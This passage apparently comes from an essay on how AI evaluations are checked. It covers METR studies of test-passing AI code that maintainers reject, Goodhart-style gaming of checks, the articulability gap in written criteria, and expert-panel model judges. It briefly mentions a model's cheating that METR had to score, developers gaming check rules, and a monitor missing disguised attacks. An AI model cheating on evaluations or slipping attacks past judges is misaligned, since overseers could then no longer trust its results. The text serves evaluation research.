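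Only four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The result may not apply to ordinary code, because METR's staff did the reviewing instead of the projects' maintainers, and both projects have high standards.

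Some of these faults are also easy to detect automatically. A program can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests run. The original tests missed these faults because they were not written to look for them.

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which were which. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, so METR used that as its baseline. A model would score 50% if they accepted 34% of its changes.

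On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the automatic tests, and found only one exception when it checked 27 issues. OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many more tests that reject correct solutions, though it deliberately examined problems that models struggled with. If such tests are common, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may have changed since. By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models speed up software developers, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed them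 down.

AI reviewers don't yet seem able to fully replace the maintainers. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), four automated reviewers each addressed between 20% and 32% of the concerns human reviewers raised, and together they addressed 41.5%. Many of their comments were useful, but they tended to be about issues other than those the human reviewers raised.

The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, which suggests that their standard is noisy or has shifted since then. It may also be the wrong standard for a safety evaluation. An attacker doesn't need well-documented code, so an exploit that a maintainer would reject for its style could be just as dangerous.

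### When the purpose of a test changes

This dependence on purpose is the basis of the first of three arguments against relying on fixed checks:

1. A check is good or bad only for a particular purpose.
2. Purposes change as models gain new abilities and people find new uses for them.
3. Organisations need months to write, agree on and adopt a new check.
4. In the meantime, an evaluation can pass the old check without serving its new purpose.

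Saturated benchmarks are a simple example. HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks that includes HarmBench, has three other datasets that plausibly measure refusal. Stewart and colleagues found that, on average, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items in each. Software can still run and score them, but the scores barely distinguish the models.

The best objection to relying on human judgement is that it goes out of date, as tests do. An expert who learned to assess chatbots may keep looking for rude answers when the main danger is an agent with access to a company's servers. A programmer could update an automated check in an afternoon, but retraining a group of experts takes much longer. This is a good reason to revise checks often and to doubt experts whose experience is old. But someone still has to notice that the purpose of an evaluation has changed. A program can detect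 that every model is scoring 95%, but working out that evaluators should be testing for a different danger would be much harder to automate.

### When a check becomes a target

The second argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people try to do well on it:

1. A check looks for a sign of a good evaluation, such as the number of attempts.
2. Once the check is public, people who want to pass it know which sign to produce.
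3. Producing the sign is often cheaper than doing the work it is supposed to indicate.
4. Some people will therefore produce the sign without doing the work, and passing the check becomes weaker evidence.

If a rule required ten attempts, the invented developer could comply by giving each attempt a tiny token budget. A regulator could then add a minimum budget, but the developer could choose a harness that wastes most of the tokens.

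However, some checks are difficult to pass without achieving their aim. If an outside organisation keeps the final test items secret, a developer can't tune its prompts to them. Unwritten standards can be gamed too, for instance by hiring an evaluator who is easily impressed. The risk of gaming is therefore a better reason to use several checks, and keep some of their contents private, than to leave standards unwritten. A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't examine the test items.

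### When nobody foresaw the case

The third argument applies Wittgenstein's point about rules to evaluation:

1. No written rule settles how to apply it to every new case.
2. Capable models keep producing cases that a check's authors did not foresee.
3. Applying a check will therefore sometimes require judgement that the check does not contain.

METR had to use such judgement when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The problem also affects older and simpler kinds of inspection. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Extra rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review each other's work did.

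That finding supports the argument, but it also shows that people can be very inconsistent when they judge alone. A more serious objection is that the judgement doesn't have to be human. People learn unwritten standards from examples, and perhaps a model could do the same.

### How much of a judgement people can write down

Spangher and colleagues published the best available evidence on this question in October 2026. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a journal's readers cited a paper or a project accepted a piece of code. They turned these into 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. None of the tasks was a safety evaluation.

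For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred. The first used only programs, which can check things like whether code runs. The second added written criteria that a language model applied, such as whether a proof skips a step. The third was a model trained on the texts and people's decisions, so it could learn preferences nobody had stated.

They measured each method by how often it ranked a preferred text above one that was not preferred. Guessing would give 50%. For votes on short stories posted online, the written criteria achieved 66.5% and the fully trained model 79.2%. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

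$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}\approx 0.57$$

or 57%. The other 43% is what the researchers call the articulability gap, though correcting for misleading features of the texts may reduce it to about 34%.

Written criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Results also varied between tasks within a field, and the two together missed up to 28% on individual coding tasks. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness did little better than chance at predicting which answers people would accept, because a correct answer can still be hard to follow.

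The researchers tried to close the gaps by searching for more criteria, improving the criteria's wording and using better model judges, but substantial gaps remained. They do not attribute the remaining gaps to tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out some other explanations but have not proved this one. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement, which fits Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to a group.

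They also found a weak sign of the Goodhart problem. They had models write a set of answers to each prompt, then ranked the answers using both the written criteria and the fully trained model. The trained model's top-ranked answer came at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked answer came at only about the 60th percentile by the trained model. Choosing answers by the written criteria seems to lose some of what people value but don't state. But the researchers had no human ratings of these answers and did not train a model to satisfy the criteria.

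Peer review is probably the closest comparison for evaluation standards, since reviewers also judge whether a study supports its conclusions. Criteria and programs captured 61% of the predictable preference in decisions to accept a paper. If judgements about safety evaluations were similar, a checklist would be useful but would miss a great deal.

### Learning a standard from examples

The same study contains the best evidence that a model can learn an unwritten standard. When the trained model and the written criteria favoured different papers, the model matched the reviewers' decision about twice as often as the criteria did, and was right about citations 4.4 times as often. It learned what reviewers and readers wanted beyond those criteria only from their decisions.

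Such a model answers the third argument because it doesn't need a rule for every case. But it learns people's preferences, which may include prejudices and passing fashions. The researchers could remove the effects of dozens of misleading features because they had thought to look for them. A developer who fails an evaluation would also want a better explanation than "your paperwork resembled earlier failures".

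Evaluators have far fewer examples to learn from. The study's task on accepted papers used more than 150,000 submissions, whereas Staufer and colleagues could score only 20 reports on leading models from a period of about two years. There is also no reliable record of which evaluations turned out to be right, so someone would have to create the labels.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose that panels of experts do this. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and says it can test customer-specific tasks. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

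Senior experts first judge AI answers in interviews and explain their reasoning. Staff turn the interviews into written standards, and other experts use these to label a sample of answers. A senior expert settles disagreements, though some hard cases go to a larger group and then a majority vote. The team then adjusts a model judge until its verdicts match the agreed labels. Unlike in learning by example alone, the team puts as much of the experts' reasoning into words as it can.

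They tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts agreed well about what type of source an answer cited (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha) and fairly well about whether the answer was neutral (0.72). Their agreement on the direction of political bias was 0.65, just below the team's minimum of 0.67. The judge matched the agreed labels well on all three, but its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.37).

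For comparison, the team asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for judging sources. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79 on Cohen's kappa at identifying bad sources, while the agents' versions scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents received no labelled examples and only one chance to revise their work, so the test can't show whether the experts' reasoning made the difference or their labels alone would have been enough.

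Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have produced different labels, and that settling every disagreement hides cases in which the right answer is unclear. They also need new experts and standards for each subject. In a safety evaluation, a panel of the developer's staff might accept risks that the public would not. Outside evaluators would have more distance from the developer, but many of them share the same training, employers and friends. Either panel might exclude the people a cyberattack would harm.

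New kinds of behaviour are a problem even for a well-chosen panel, because its labels come from cases that have already happened. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to keep about 65% of their test questions fixed and refresh the rest as the subject changes, but refreshing questions helps only after someone has noticed a change.

A judge's overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 transcripts, of which 990 are of a familiar kind and ten show a new way of disguising an attack. If it grades 95% of the familiar ones correctly and all ten new ones incorrectly, its accuracy is still 94%. A person who read 100 of the transcripts at random would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and would then have to recognise it as an attack.
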